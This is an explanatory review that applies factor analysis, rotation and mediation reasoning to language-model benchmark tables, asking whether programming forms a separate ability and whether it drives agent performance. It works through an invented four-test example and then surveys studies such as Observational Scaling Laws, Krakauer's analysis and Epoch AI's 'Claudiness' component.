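# Is programming ability a separate factor in language models, and does it explain their success as agents?

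## What it would mean for coding to be a separate factor that explains agent success

Large language models generate text, including program code, by predicting what comes next in a sequence. Researchers compare them using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark might consist of exam questions, math problems, programming exercises or faults to repair in real software. A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the others, and statistical summaries of the scores usually show one large general dimension. Some also show a smaller dimension related to programming.

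Developers also use such models as agents, which take many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line until they finish a task. Much of that work involves software, which might suggest that programming is a distinct ability and that it makes models good agents. This conclusion combines several claims that need different evidence. If it is right, a developer could improve a bookkeeping agent by training its model on code. The same training would improve little besides the model's programming if coding skill only accompanies agent success.

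### The table of models and benchmarks

Most of the evidence starts from a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. Such tables often have missing scores, because nobody runs every old model on every new test. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, built a table of 39 models and 14 benchmarks with scores in 42% of the cells. Only 21% of the models had scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of code repair tasks from real software projects. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, evaluated 60 models on 44 tasks.

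The methods for analysing these tables come from psychometrics, the study of mental tests, where the rows are people. Models differ from people in ways that affect the result. Krakauer points out that models are not independent draws from a population, because developers design each one to improve on the last, so later models are better than early ones at everything and all the correlations rise. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, gives a similar warning about benchmarks with results from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), because models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, adds that companies may release only the models that did well in internal testing.

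In an agentic benchmark, a model takes many steps with tools in an environment and is scored on the outcome. According to *Agent psychometrics* (2026), these benchmarks differ from question-and-answer benchmarks in that the model has to call tools, explore its environment and submit a solution. Unit tests (small programs that check whether code behaves as it should) or a check of the environment's final state then determine whether the solution worked.

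A harness, or scaffold, is the software that connects a model to its environment by giving it tools, prompts and a control loop. A score on an agentic task therefore depends on both the model and the harness, and an analyst who ignores the harness can credit the model with success that came from its tools. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026), a comparison of 19 coding agents, found that changing the harness raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate by 20 percentage points. The harness mattered less for stronger models. Agents that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet in different harnesses had the same outcome on 71% of 500 tasks, compared with 93% for Claude Opus 4.5. *Agent psychometrics* separates the two influences by estimating one ability for the model and another for the harness. It uses item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' abilities and test difficulties together.

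### Components, factors, loadings and rotation

Principal component analysis replaces the columns of the table with weighted sums of them, called components. The first component captures as much of the variation between models as possible. Each later component captures as much of the remaining variation as possible and is uncorrelated with the earlier ones. A component's eigenvalue is the amount of variation it captures, counting each benchmark's variation as one, so the eigenvalues for four benchmarks add up to four. A benchmark's loading on a component is the correlation between them, and the square of the loading is the share of the benchmark's variation that the component accounts for.

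Factor analysis assumes that a model's benchmark scores arise from a few unobserved factors, plus something peculiar to each benchmark. Kearns writes this as x = Lf + e, where x holds the model's scores, f its standing on the factors, L the loadings that connect the two, and e the part peculiar to each benchmark. Maimon and colleagues split each benchmark's variation into its communality, which the shared factors explain, and its uniqueness, which they do not. Kearns describes component analysis as a factor model with e set to zero, so the effect of an odd answer format in a single benchmark ends up in the components. However, *The Truth about Principal Components and Factor Analysis* (2009), a set of lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University, rates factor analysis no better in practice at accounting for variation, and warns that the dimensions from either method may be "more-or-less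 convenient fictions and summaries".

A general factor is a dimension on which nearly all benchmarks load positively. A coding factor would be a further dimension on which programming tests load more than other tests do. Both terms describe a pattern of correlations and leave its cause open. Krakauer borrows psychology's distinction between a general factor as a statistical regularity and a general factor as a single capacity that makes the scores correlate. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* draws the same distinction by describing two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but the scores follow much the same pattern because customers want all of the abilities and developers work on each one separately.

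Other mechanisms can also produce a general factor without a general ability. Kearns argues that the dominant factor in several studies is a stand-in for model size, which raises most scores at once. The Carnegie Mellon University notes revive a model that the psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1914, in which each test draws on a random sample from a huge pool of unrelated small skills. Because the samples overlap, the tests correlate in the same pattern that a single factor would produce. In a simulation with 500 such skills, 11 tests and 50 test-takers, the usual test of fit had little or no power to detect that there was no single factor.

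Two factors define a plane in which each benchmark is a point, and rotation turns the axes of that plane without moving the points. The new axes fit the scores exactly as well, but all the loadings change, and so do the names that seem to fit the axes. L. L. Thurstone, who developed the analysis of several factors at once, compared the choice of axes to one in physics. He argued in *The Vectors of Mind* (Thurstone, 1934) that whether we describe an acceleration by one force or by several along chosen axes is a matter of convenience.

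### Existence, dominance and mediation

The conclusion that coding is a separate factor that explains agent success combines three claims. The existence claim is that programming tests share variation that the general factor does not account for. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan et al., 2024) interprets the third component of its table as such a factor, which it calls "programming capability". The dominance claim is that agentic benchmarks load more on the coding factor than on the general factor. The mediation claim is a causal one, that general ability raises agent success by raising coding skill.

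The existence claim can be true even if the dominance claim is false. For example, programming tests might all require familiarity with particular code libraries, which an agent that books travel hardly needs. The dominance claim can also be true without the mediation claim, because a developer may train the same model separately on programming exercises and agent exercises. The model would then score unusually well on both, although neither skill produced the other.

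Coding skill could mediate the effect of general ability on agent success even if coding is not a separate factor. If general ability completely determined a model's coding skill, coding tests would share no variation beyond what general ability explains, so they would not form their own factor. Models with more general ability could still be better agents because they code better.

### An invented example with four tests

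Take four tests: knowledge (K), mathematics (M), coding (C) and agent tasks (A). The correlations between them, across some set of models, are invented for the example:

| | K | M | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| M | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 |
| A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |

These figures are close to real ones. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

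The eigenvalues of this table are 3.0, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. All four tests load equally on the first component, which is therefore a general one. The second is a contrast, with coding and agent tasks at one end and knowledge and mathematics at the other. The remaining two are small, and an analyst would normally drop them. Turning the two retained axes by 45 degrees gives the loadings on the right:

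| Test | General component | Contrast component | Coding-and-agent axis | Knowledge-and-mathematics axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 0.87 | −0.39 | 0.34 | 0.89 |
| M | 0.87 | −0.39 | 0.34 | 0.89 |
| C | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.34 |
| A | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.34 |

Before the rotation, the general component explains 75% of the variation in agent scores (0.87 squared) and the contrast explains 15%, so an analyst would report that agent success is mostly general ability, with a modest contribution from coding. After the rotation, the coding-and-agent axis explains 79% and the other axis 11%, so the same analyst would report that agent success loads mainly on coding. The data cannot show which description is right, because both pairs of axes fit equally well. Both account for 90% of the variation in agent scores and imply a correlation of 0.60 between knowledge and agent tasks. Both also imply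 a correlation of 0.90 between coding and agent tasks, when the actual correlation is 0.80.

Varimax, a standard rotation rule that seeks axes on which each test loads either heavily or hardly at all, picks exactly these 45-degree axes. Two careful teams with the same table could therefore publish opposite conclusions because one of them rotated the axes by default.

Jensen (1992), writing about human mental tests, objected that rotation to uncorrelated axes merely hides the general factor among the others. The table partly supports this objection, because knowledge and mathematics still load 0.34 on the coding-and-agent axis, which therefore still includes some of what all four tests share. An alternative is to give every test a loading of 0.77 on a general factor, then add one factor for the coding and agent tests and another for knowledge and mathematics, each with loadings of 0.45. This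 reproduces all six correlations, apart from rounding. The general factor then explains 60% of the variance in agent scores and the coding-and-agent factor explains 20%, while the remaining 20% is specific to the agent test. This seems the fairest of the three descriptions because it keeps the general and coding factors separate, so their contributions can be compared. But it uses three factors to describe four tests, and the table is too small to establish that they are the right three.

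Published figures can also be misread, because some analyses, including Epoch AI's, report a component's weights instead of its loadings. In the example, the agent test has a weight of 0.5 on both the general component and the contrast, because the usual convention scales each set of weights to the same length. A reader who mistook these weights for loadings would think that both components mattered equally to agent scores, when one explains five times as much as the other.

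The answer also depends on which tests are in the table. Thurstone noted that the exact definition of the most conspicuous factor changes from one set of tests to another. Suppose we add two more coding tests to the example, each correlating at 0.8 with C, with A and with each other, and at 0.6 with K and M. The first component now explains 80% of the variance in agent scores and the second only 5%, although the models haven't changed. The "general" component reflects coding more than before because most of the tests are now coding or agent tests. A study with many programming benchmarks could therefore make coding look unimportant to agents, because its general factor would already include coding ability.

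### Mediation in the same table

Analysts usually test mediation with regression. Here, knowledge stands for general ability, and the regression predicts agent scores from knowledge and coding together. The weight on coding is (0.8 − 0.6 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.6²) = 0.69, and the weight on knowledge is (0.6 − 0.8 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.6²) = 0.19. If knowledge raises coding and coding raises agent success, the path through coding contributes 0.60 × 0.69 = 0.41, about two thirds of the 0.60 correlation between knowledge and agent scores. The remaining 0.19 would be the direct effect of knowledge.

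The calculation assumes that knowledge raises coding skill and coding skill raises agent skill. If knowledge instead raises agent skill, which then raises coding skill, the arithmetic gives the same 0.41 for the path from knowledge through agent skill to coding. *Revisiting Equivalent Structural Models Through the Mediation Models' Markov Equivalence Class* (Cintron and Thoemmes, 2026) treats this as a general problem of the three-variable mediation model, which belongs to a class of causal diagrams that cannot be distinguished using the data. The paper shows how this complicates any causal interpretation of the model. Rerunning the regression with the arrows reversed and keeping the version that looks better does not solve the problem, and Thoemmes and Lemmer (2019) advise against doing so where the reversed model is equivalent.

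A common cause could also explain the results. In the model with a general factor and a factor for each pair of tests, coding ability does not affect agent performance. Something else, perhaps a developer's decision to invest in software work, raises both scores. The regression still gives coding a weight of 0.69, even though improving coding directly would not raise the agent score. Part of this error comes from using a single knowledge test to measure general ability. With a perfect measure of the general factor, the weight on coding would fall to 0.50, but not to zero, because the regression would still not include the shared cause.

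To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to change a model's coding skill and measure the effect on its success as an agent. Thoemmes and Lemmer recommend experimental designs for mediation claims in general, and with language models the available intervention is training.

### What would count for and against each claim

Kearns's two criteria for a separate ability apply to the claim that a coding factor exists. Programming tests should correlate with one another (convergent validity), and more strongly than they do with tests of other things (discriminant validity). Checking this requires several coding tests from different makers. With only one coding test and one agent test, as in the example, a factor on which both load could just as well be called "agent". The factor should also reappear when the analyst changes the set of models. *BenchScope* (2026) applied this check to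 the individual tasks of BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and found that only the first two components were reproducible across subsets of models.

If a varied table of scores that included several coding tests yielded no more factors than expected by chance, that would count against the existence of a separate coding factor. The usual check is parallel analysis, which compares the table's eigenvalues with those of random tables. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied it to 10 benchmarks and 156 models and found a single factor. A coding factor would also have weak support if it disappeared when the analyst removed coding-specialised models, which have had extra training on software work. The Carnegie Mellon University notes cite a proof that a statistical model with two continuous factors has the same correlations as some mixture of three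 distinct groups, so an apparent scale of coding skill may only reflect a few kinds of language model in one table.

For the dominance claim to hold, the loadings should favour coding whether or not the analyst rotates the axes, and especially in a solution that keeps a general factor. They should also favour coding for agent tasks that involve no programming, because otherwise the choice of benchmarks could make the claim appear true. A representative list in *PACE* (2026) includes four agentic benchmarks. Three of them, SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Multimodal and SWT-Bench, are software tests. The fourth, GAIA, poses questions to a general assistant. A high coding loading for the software tests would show little more than that programming tests resemble one another. If the coding loading fell to or below the general factor's once the software tasks were removed, the dominance claim would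 be false for agents in general, though it might still hold for coding agents.

Factor loadings of any size cannot settle the mediation claim. One way to test it is to train a model on code, without agent exercises, and compare it with a copy without that training in the same harness. If the causal order in the example were right, a gain of one standard deviation in coding, with knowledge unchanged, would raise the agent score by 0.69 standard deviations, whereas under a common cause it would not raise the score at all. Training that made a model a much better agent without improving its coding would also count against the claim, at least in the strong form in which coding is the main route.

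## What factor studies of general benchmarks find about coding

Since 2023, several teams have applied component or factor analysis to tables of ordinary benchmark scores. Nearly all found one dominant dimension, and only *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* names a dimension after programming. However, most of the tables contain one programming test or none, which is too few to establish a coding factor. The absence of a coding factor in those studies therefore does not show that none exists.

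### Tables without programming tests

Burnell and colleagues published one of the first factor analyses of general benchmarks in 2023, using 29 models and 27 cognitive tasks. They found three factors that together explained 82% of the variation in scores, and interpreted them as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Maimon and colleagues describe the tasks as classification and short reasoning exercises, so the analysis was unlikely to find a coding factor.

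Ilić found a single factor in the same year, which explained 85% of performance on the Open LLM Leaderboard and GLUE. GLUE tests sentence understanding, and the Open LLM Leaderboard had no programming test at the time. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac studied 591 models on 12 benchmarks. As Krakauer reports, their general factor explained about 66% of the variation, and they preferred to call it achievement rather than intelligence. They used confirmatory factor analysis, which can find a coding factor only if the analyst proposes one, because it checks how well the scores fit a grouping chosen beforehand, in this case four broad kinds of ability.

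Maimon and colleagues used the widest range of tests, with 44 tasks, and kept eight factors, including general language understanding, long-document comprehension, specialised knowledge and graduate-level reasoning. None of the eight concerns coding, and none of the tasks that define them is a programming test. The closest are mathematics tests such as GSM8K, a set of school word problems, which loads 0.46 on the specialised knowledge factor and 0.39 on one they call precision and fidelity.

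Maimon and colleagues removed a random 30% of the models in five separate runs, and all eight factors reappeared each time with little change. A few unusual models are therefore unlikely to have produced the factors, but this test can't reveal abilities that the tasks did not cover. The eight factors also don't contradict the studies that found a single factor. The method forces the factors to be uncorrelated, and Jensen's objection to rotation applies here too, because a general factor can be spread across several uncorrelated ones.

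Kearns analysed scores on parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of short reasoning and language puzzles. None of them asks for a program, so his results matter mainly for the general factor. He built a statistical model in which a language model's size affects its abilities, and its abilities affect its scores, with some measurement error. The dominant factor, which he attributes to size, then disappeared. His statistical model also predicted scores on unfamiliar tests better than the component method of *Observational Scaling Laws*. If size also contributes to the dominant factor in tables that include programming tests, part of what coding shares with other abilities is model size, and a coding factor might be easier to see among models of equal size.

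### The component named after programming

*Observational Scaling Laws* covers 77 base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. They come from 21 families, each a set of models of different sizes that one developer trained in much the same way. The paper uses their scores on eight benchmarks. MMLU tests general knowledge, while ARC-C, HellaSwag and Winogrande test common-sense reasoning. GSM8K tests mathematics, TruthfulQA tests truthfulness, and XWinograd tests performance in several languages. The only programming test is HumanEval, in which a model completes short Python functions and unit tests check the results.

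The first principal component is a weighted average of all the benchmarks and explains nearly 80% of the variation. The second gives most weight to mathematics and coding, and the paper calls it reasoning. The third mainly reflects HumanEval, so the paper calls it "programming capability". Together, the three components explain about 97% of the variation.

The second component may reflect the form of the answer as well as reasoning, because GSM8K and HumanEval are the only two of the eight benchmarks in which the model has to write out an answer. The others are multiple choice.

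The third component, named after programming, is also small. The second and third together explain about 17% of the variation, so the third explains at most half of that, or about 8.5%. Each of the eight benchmarks would contribute 12.5% if all counted equally, so the third component explains less variation than one typical benchmark contributes. We would expect this if the component were mostly what remained of HumanEval after the first two components.

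The paper kept three components because they accounted for most of the variation and gave the best predictions in most of its experiments, which included predicting agents' scores. This rule is sensible for prediction, but a component can improve predictions without representing an ability, for instance if it reflects a training practice that affects several results.

### Why one programming test is not enough

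The problem with a single test can be written as an equation. Suppose a model's HumanEval score is

h = a·g + b·c + e,

where g is general ability, c is coding ability and e is everything peculiar to HumanEval. The peculiar part might include familiarity with short Python functions, or exposure to the test's published answers during training. Assume that g, c and e are uncorrelated, that h, g and c each have a variance of one, and that none of the other tests depends on coding.

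The correlations between HumanEval and the other tests then depend on a, but not on b. The variance of HumanEval shows only that b² plus the variance of e equals 1 − a². Coding ability could account for all or none of this sum without changing any correlation, so the table doesn't show how to divide it.

If a second programming test has the score a′·g + b′·c + e′, and its peculiarities are unrelated to those of HumanEval, the correlation between the two tests is aa′ + bb′. An analyst who knows a and a′ from the other tests can then work out bb′, the part due to coding. Three programming tests are enough to find each test's loading on the coding factor separately.

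Component analysis does not separate the variation unique to one test from the variation that tests share, so a single programming test can produce its own component. When Maimon and colleagues repeated their work with component analysis, a single task dominated several of the components, and those after the first matched their original factors poorly. The third component in *Observational Scaling Laws* could also be the product of a single test.

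### Models that developers built for code

The choice of models also helped to produce the third component. Four of the 21 families, CodeLlama, StarCoder, StarCoder2 and DeepSeek-Coder, are coding-specialised. CodeLlama is especially informative because its developer made it by training Llama 2 further, so the two can be compared at the same size. These are the scores that *Observational Scaling Laws* lists for the versions with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model):

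| Benchmark | Llama 2 7B | CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 12.8% | 33.5% |
| MMLU | 43.8% | 31.1% |
| ARC-C | 53.1% | 39.9% |
| HellaSwag | 77.7% | 60.8% |
| XWinograd | 75.5% | 73.0% |

The extra training raised the model's HumanEval score by 21 percentage points and lowered its MMLU score by 13 and its HellaSwag score by 17. Component analysis of any table with several such models will find a direction in which HumanEval scores rise while scores on knowledge and common sense fall, because the developers' training produced that pattern.

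If training can raise coding scores while most others fall, coding must be at least partly separable from other abilities. But this only shows that developers can separate them when they specialise a model. The evidence that general-purpose models differ in the same way still comes from one benchmark.

Some variation of this kind also exists outside the four families. Phi-2, a small model from a family trained on synthetic data, scored 49% on HumanEval and 58% on MMLU. Yi-34B, a much larger general model, scored lower on HumanEval (27%) but higher on MMLU (76%). Removing the code families might therefore shrink the third component without eliminating it. The paper also found similar components in a table of instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, but again HumanEval was the only programming test and the models included a version of CodeLlama.

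### One programming test among newer models

Krakauer also relied on HumanEval but reached a different result. His main analysis covers the 19 models with complete scores on five tests: MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval, MATH (competition problems) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). The first component explains 90% of the variation. HumanEval has a weight of 0.45 on it, and all five weights lie between 0.44 and 0.46.

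These figures are weights, so we have to convert them to loadings to see how much of the variation in HumanEval scores the component explains. With an eigenvalue of 4.50, a weight of 0.45 corresponds to a loading of about 0.95. The general component therefore explains about 91% of the variation, which leaves 9% for coding ability and the test's peculiarities combined.

The second component explains 7% of the variation in the table, but only about 4% of the variation in HumanEval. GSM8K and HumanEval are at one end, and GPQA and MATH are at the other. Krakauer calls this a contrast between execution and reasoning. The form of the answer can't fully explain this contrast, because MATH also requires a written answer. School arithmetic (GSM8K) has a larger weight on the component than programming (HumanEval) does, so it isn't a coding dimension either.

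Krakauer then removes the first component. HumanEval still correlates positively with GSM8K (0.53), but negatively with GPQA (−0.68) and MMLU (−0.40). He concludes that knowledge trades off against code once the general component is removed.

The negative correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because the calculation produces them. The five weights are almost equal, so removing the first component is much like subtracting each model's average across the tests, which leaves five remainders that add up to about zero. If five quantities always add up to zero and vary equally, their average correlation is exactly −0.25, and Krakauer's average is −0.24. The positive correlation that remains between HumanEval and GSM8K is more informative. However, when he used four tests instead of five, this correlation changed sign between the models of March 2023 to March 2024 and those of the following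 six months.

Adding a sixth test, MMLU-Pro, lowers HumanEval's weight on the first component to 0.20. By the same conversion as before, this general component now explains about 15% of the variation in HumanEval scores instead of 91%. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, has a correlation of only 0.04 with HumanEval, which Krakauer takes as a sign that code generation and hard general knowledge are nearly independent.

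The correlation of 0.04 is poor evidence for a separate coding ability. The set of models has changed, though HumanEval is the same, and only nine models have scores on all six tests. With so few models, a correlation of 0.04 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.64 to 0.69. MMLU-Pro is also a newer benchmark, so the models with scores on it tend to be recent and strong. If they all do well on HumanEval, small differences between them matter more and the correlation falls. Krakauer makes this point about saturated benchmarks in general.

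### Two programming tests and 156 models

The factor analysis in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* avoids several of these problems. It includes 156 models and two programming tests, LiveCodeBench and SciCode, the second of which scientists wrote from research problems. It also includes two agentic benchmarks. Terminal-Bench sets tasks in a command line, and τ-Bench tests agents in conversation with a simulated user. The one factor that the analysis retained explains 75% of the variation in the ten benchmarks. An appendix gives their loadings, and squaring them gives the share of each benchmark's variation that the factor explains:

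| Benchmark | What it tests | Loading | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 0.943 | 89% |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 0.926 | 86% |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 0.922 | 85% |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long texts | 0.875 | 77% |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 0.870 | 76% |
| IFBench | Following instructions | 0.861 | 74% |
| Terminal-Bench | Agent tasks in a command line | 0.834 | 70% |
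| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | 0.825 | 68% |
| τ-Bench | Agent tasks in conversation | 0.818 | 67% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | 0.768 | 59% |

The programming tests, LiveCodeBench and SciCode, have the second and third highest loadings on the general factor, above MMLU-Pro. If coding were largely separate from general ability, we would expect their loadings to be lower.

In a one-factor model, the correlation between two tests should equal the product of their loadings. That product is 0.85 for LiveCodeBench and SciCode, and 0.87 for LiveCodeBench and GPQA Diamond. If there were a coding factor, the actual correlation between the two programming tests, LiveCodeBench and SciCode, would be well above 0.85, but the paper does not report individual correlations. The product for LiveCodeBench and MMLU-Pro is 0.76, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that coding and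 hard knowledge are independent, though Krakauer used a different programming test.

The loadings also limit the size of any coding factor. The general factor leaves 14% of the variation in LiveCodeBench and 15% in SciCode unexplained. An additional coding factor could explain roughly that much at most, and some of that variation must come from random error and the peculiarities of each test.

This is the strongest evidence against a large coding factor in general benchmarks, but the models again differ greatly in overall strength. Kearns's criticism may apply, since differences in size could raise all ten loadings. The analysis does not test whether LiveCodeBench and SciCode would separate from the other benchmarks among models of similar size and date.

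### Correlations within and across categories

Epoch AI measured the agreement between benchmarks with rank correlations and did not extract factors. Rank correlations compare the order of the models on two tests, so they depend less on the scale of the scores. The average correlation across 15 benchmarks was 0.73. Epoch AI also sorted the benchmarks by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median correlation was 0.79 within categories and 0.68 between them, which suggests that benchmarks in the same category have only a little more in common than benchmarks in general.

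If every benchmark has the same loading on a general factor and the same loading on a factor for its own category, the correlation between benchmarks in different categories is the square of the general loading. The extra correlation within a category is the square of the category loading. As a rough estimate under this assumption, the general factor would explain 68% of the variation in each benchmark and the category factor 11%.

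That 11% is an average over all the categories. Epoch AI did not report a separate median for coding, so coding tests might agree with one another more or less closely than mathematics tests do. Some pairs of benchmarks also have only five models in common, and with so few models, the difference between 0.68 and 0.79 for any one pair could easily be chance.

The wide span of release dates raises the correlations here too. Epoch AI says this partly explains why FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, has high correlations even though current models differ on it.

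Krakauer tried to remove this effect from his own table by subtracting the trend over time from each benchmark. The first component then explained 77% of the variation instead of 90%, and all the correlations stayed positive. The general dimension therefore reflects more than progress over time, although the time trend hides some of the differences between models. HumanEval still correlated most strongly with the arithmetic benchmark GSM8K, at 0.90, the highest correlation between any two benchmarks.

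### How the rule for keeping factors affects the answer

The studies also use different rules to decide how many dimensions to keep, and the choice of rule can determine the result regardless of the coding scores.

| Study | Models | Tests | Programming tests | Rule | Dimensions kept | Coding dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Observational Scaling Laws* | 77 | 8 | 1 | Variation covered and quality of prediction | 3 | Yes |
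| Krakauer, main analysis | 19 | 5 | 1 | Parallel analysis | 1 | No |
| Krakauer, with MMLU-Pro | 9 | 6 | 1 | Parallel analysis | 1 | No |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 2 | Parallel analysis | 1 | No |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | None among those that define the factors | Kaiser's rule and 85% of variation | 8 | No |

Kaiser's rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above one, meaning the component captures more variation than a single benchmark contributes. In Krakauer's table with MMLU-Pro, the second eigenvalue is 1.49, so the rule would keep the second component. Parallel analysis drops it because random data with nine models and six tests can easily produce a second eigenvalue as high as 1.92.

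Parallel analysis is the safer rule for a table this small, but it can miss a real second component when the first is very large. In Krakauer's main analysis, a second component would have needed an eigenvalue above 1.48. The five eigenvalues add up to about 5 and the first is 4.50, which leaves only about 0.5 for the other four together. No second component could have passed, even if all the remaining variance had come from coding ability, so this result is not evidence against a separate coding factor.

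The invented example with four tests has the same problem. Its second eigenvalue is 0.6, so Kaiser's rule would drop the contrast component, even though the tests clearly form two pairs. Either rule can miss a real but modest group of related tests.

The analysis of 156 models is less affected by this problem. Its general factor leaves 25% of the variation in ten tests unexplained, which is as much as 2.5 of the tests contribute. A large second factor could have appeared in that remainder, but a small one shared by only two or three programming tests could still have gone unnoticed.

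### How often a coding dimension appears

Of the eight factor studies, only *Observational Scaling Laws* reports a coding dimension, and its evidence is too little to establish a coding factor because it comes from one benchmark in a sample that includes coding-specialised models. Most of the other seven studies had no programming test that could have revealed a coding factor, and Krakauer's main analysis could not have kept a second component of any kind, so the seven do not count as independent failures to find one. Of the seven, only the analysis of 156 models clearly had more than one programming test and enough models for a useful check, and it found no separate coding factor.

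The general factor leaves 14% to 15% of the variation in the two programming tests unexplained in that analysis, and the general component leaves about 9% of the variation in HumanEval unexplained in Krakauer's main analysis. The rough calculation from Epoch AI's medians gives 11% for an average category. These figures are similar, although they come from different models and tests and none of them isolates coding. Across models that differ widely in age and size, a coding factor probably explains no more than about a tenth of the variation in programming scores. It could explain more among models of similar overall strength, where the general factor has less variation to account for.

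## What factor studies find when agentic benchmarks are included

If agents relied on a separate coding ability, programming and agent tests would share a dimension that knowledge and mathematics tests lack. The analysis of 156 models included two agentic benchmarks, Terminal-Bench and τ-Bench, and found only a general factor. Epoch AI's table has more agentic benchmarks and shows a possible second dimension. However, desktop and office tasks contribute more to that dimension than programming tests do, and models from different developers also score differently on it.

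### How Epoch AI built its components

Epoch AI started with the scores behind its Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one number for each model. It kept the benchmarks created in 2023 or later and the models with at least eight scores. If a model had results for several reasoning settings, which control how much the model reasons before answering, it used only the best result.

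The next step was a logit transformation, which replaces a score p between 0 and 1 with ln(p/(1 − p)). This stretches both ends of the scale. A gain from 90% to 95% counts as 0.75, while one from 50% to 55% counts as only 0.20, so differences between strong models still matter on tests where most of them score close to 100%.

Component analysis needs a complete table, so Epoch AI filled each gap using the five models with the most similar results, giving the closest ones the most weight. It then extracted the components and used parallel analysis to compare them with random data.

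The first component captures about half the variation, and all the benchmarks listed for it have positive weights. The second is only borderline significant, and the rest are no larger than noise would produce. The first component captures much less of the variation here than in Krakauer's main analysis (90%) or the analysis of 156 models (75%), perhaps because this table includes desktop tasks, games and visual tests.

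The second component may have been strengthened by the way missing scores were filled in, because filling in a model's scores from similar models makes it look more like them than it is. Random data with no filled-in scores would lack this extra similarity, so a component that barely exceeds the random level could be weaker than it appears.

### Where the software tests fall

Epoch AI lists the largest weights on each component until they make up about 80% of it. The squares of all the weights on a component add up to one, and the squares of the listed weights add up to 0.80 for the first component and 0.81 for the second. A benchmark missing from a list can't have a larger weight than the smallest one listed, which gives the limits in this table:

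| Benchmark | What it tests | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 0.30 | −0.26 to 0.26 |
| Aider polyglot | Programming exercises in several languages | 0.29 | −0.26 to 0.26 |
| Balrog | Games that take many steps | 0.27 | −0.26 to 0.26 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software | 0.23 | −0.26 to 0.26 |
| GSO-Bench | Making real software faster | 0.22 | −0.26 to 0.26 |
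| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 0.19 | −0.26 |
| The Agent Company | Work in a simulated company | 0.19 or less | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Desktop computer tasks | 0.19 or less | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Desktop computer tasks | 0.19 or less | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.19 or less | 0.33 |
| VPCT | Predicting from a picture where a ball will land | 0.19 or less | −0.28 |
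| VideoMME | Questions about videos | 0.19 or less | −0.35 |

The software tests are therefore among the main weights of the general component but not of the second. They may still have some weight on the second, but all the unlisted benchmarks together account for only 19% of that component.

These limits are enough to show that the first component, general ability, explains more of the variation in SWE-bench Verified than the second does. The variation a component explains in a benchmark equals the benchmark's squared weight on that component times the component's eigenvalue. For SWE-bench Verified, that is 0.053 times the first eigenvalue and at most 0.068 times the second. The second component could explain as much as the first only if its eigenvalue were at least 78% as large, which would mean capturing about 39% of all the variation in the table. It cannot be that large, because it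 barely exceeds what random data would produce. The same holds for Aider polyglot and GSO-Bench.

The Agent Company may be different. The first component, general ability, explains a share of the variation in scores on this benchmark equal to at most 0.036 times the component's eigenvalue, while the second explains 0.176 times its own eigenvalue. If the second component captures more than about 10% of the variation in the whole table, it explains more of the differences on The Agent Company than general ability does. The second component could therefore be important for office work, but the programming tests have smaller weights on it than the desktop tests do, so it would be hard to call it coding.

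"Agent work" is also an imperfect name for the second component. Balrog requires many steps in an environment too, but it belongs mainly to the general component. The second component also involves programming, because The Agent Company includes software tasks and agents in the Factorio environment act by writing Python.

The general component also includes a lot of programming. Five of the twelve benchmarks on Epoch AI's list require the model to write code: Aider polyglot, SWE-bench Verified, GSO-Bench, WeirdML (unusual machine learning problems) and CadEval (computer-aided design). Together they make up 31% of the component. Coding ability could therefore contribute to success as an agent through the component labelled "general", as in the invented example with extra coding tests.

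Neither of the first two components has programming tests at one end and science questions at the other. Aider polyglot and GPQA Diamond have almost equal weights on the first component, and the components after the second are no larger than noise. If coding were largely separate from other abilities, a table with this many programming tests should yield a component that separates them from science questions.

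### A component that sorts models by developer

The five models that score highest on the second component are all versions of Anthropic's Claude: both releases of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The five that score lowest are all from OpenAI: GPT-5, o4-mini, GPT-4o-mini and two releases of GPT-4o. Epoch AI therefore named the component "Claudiness".

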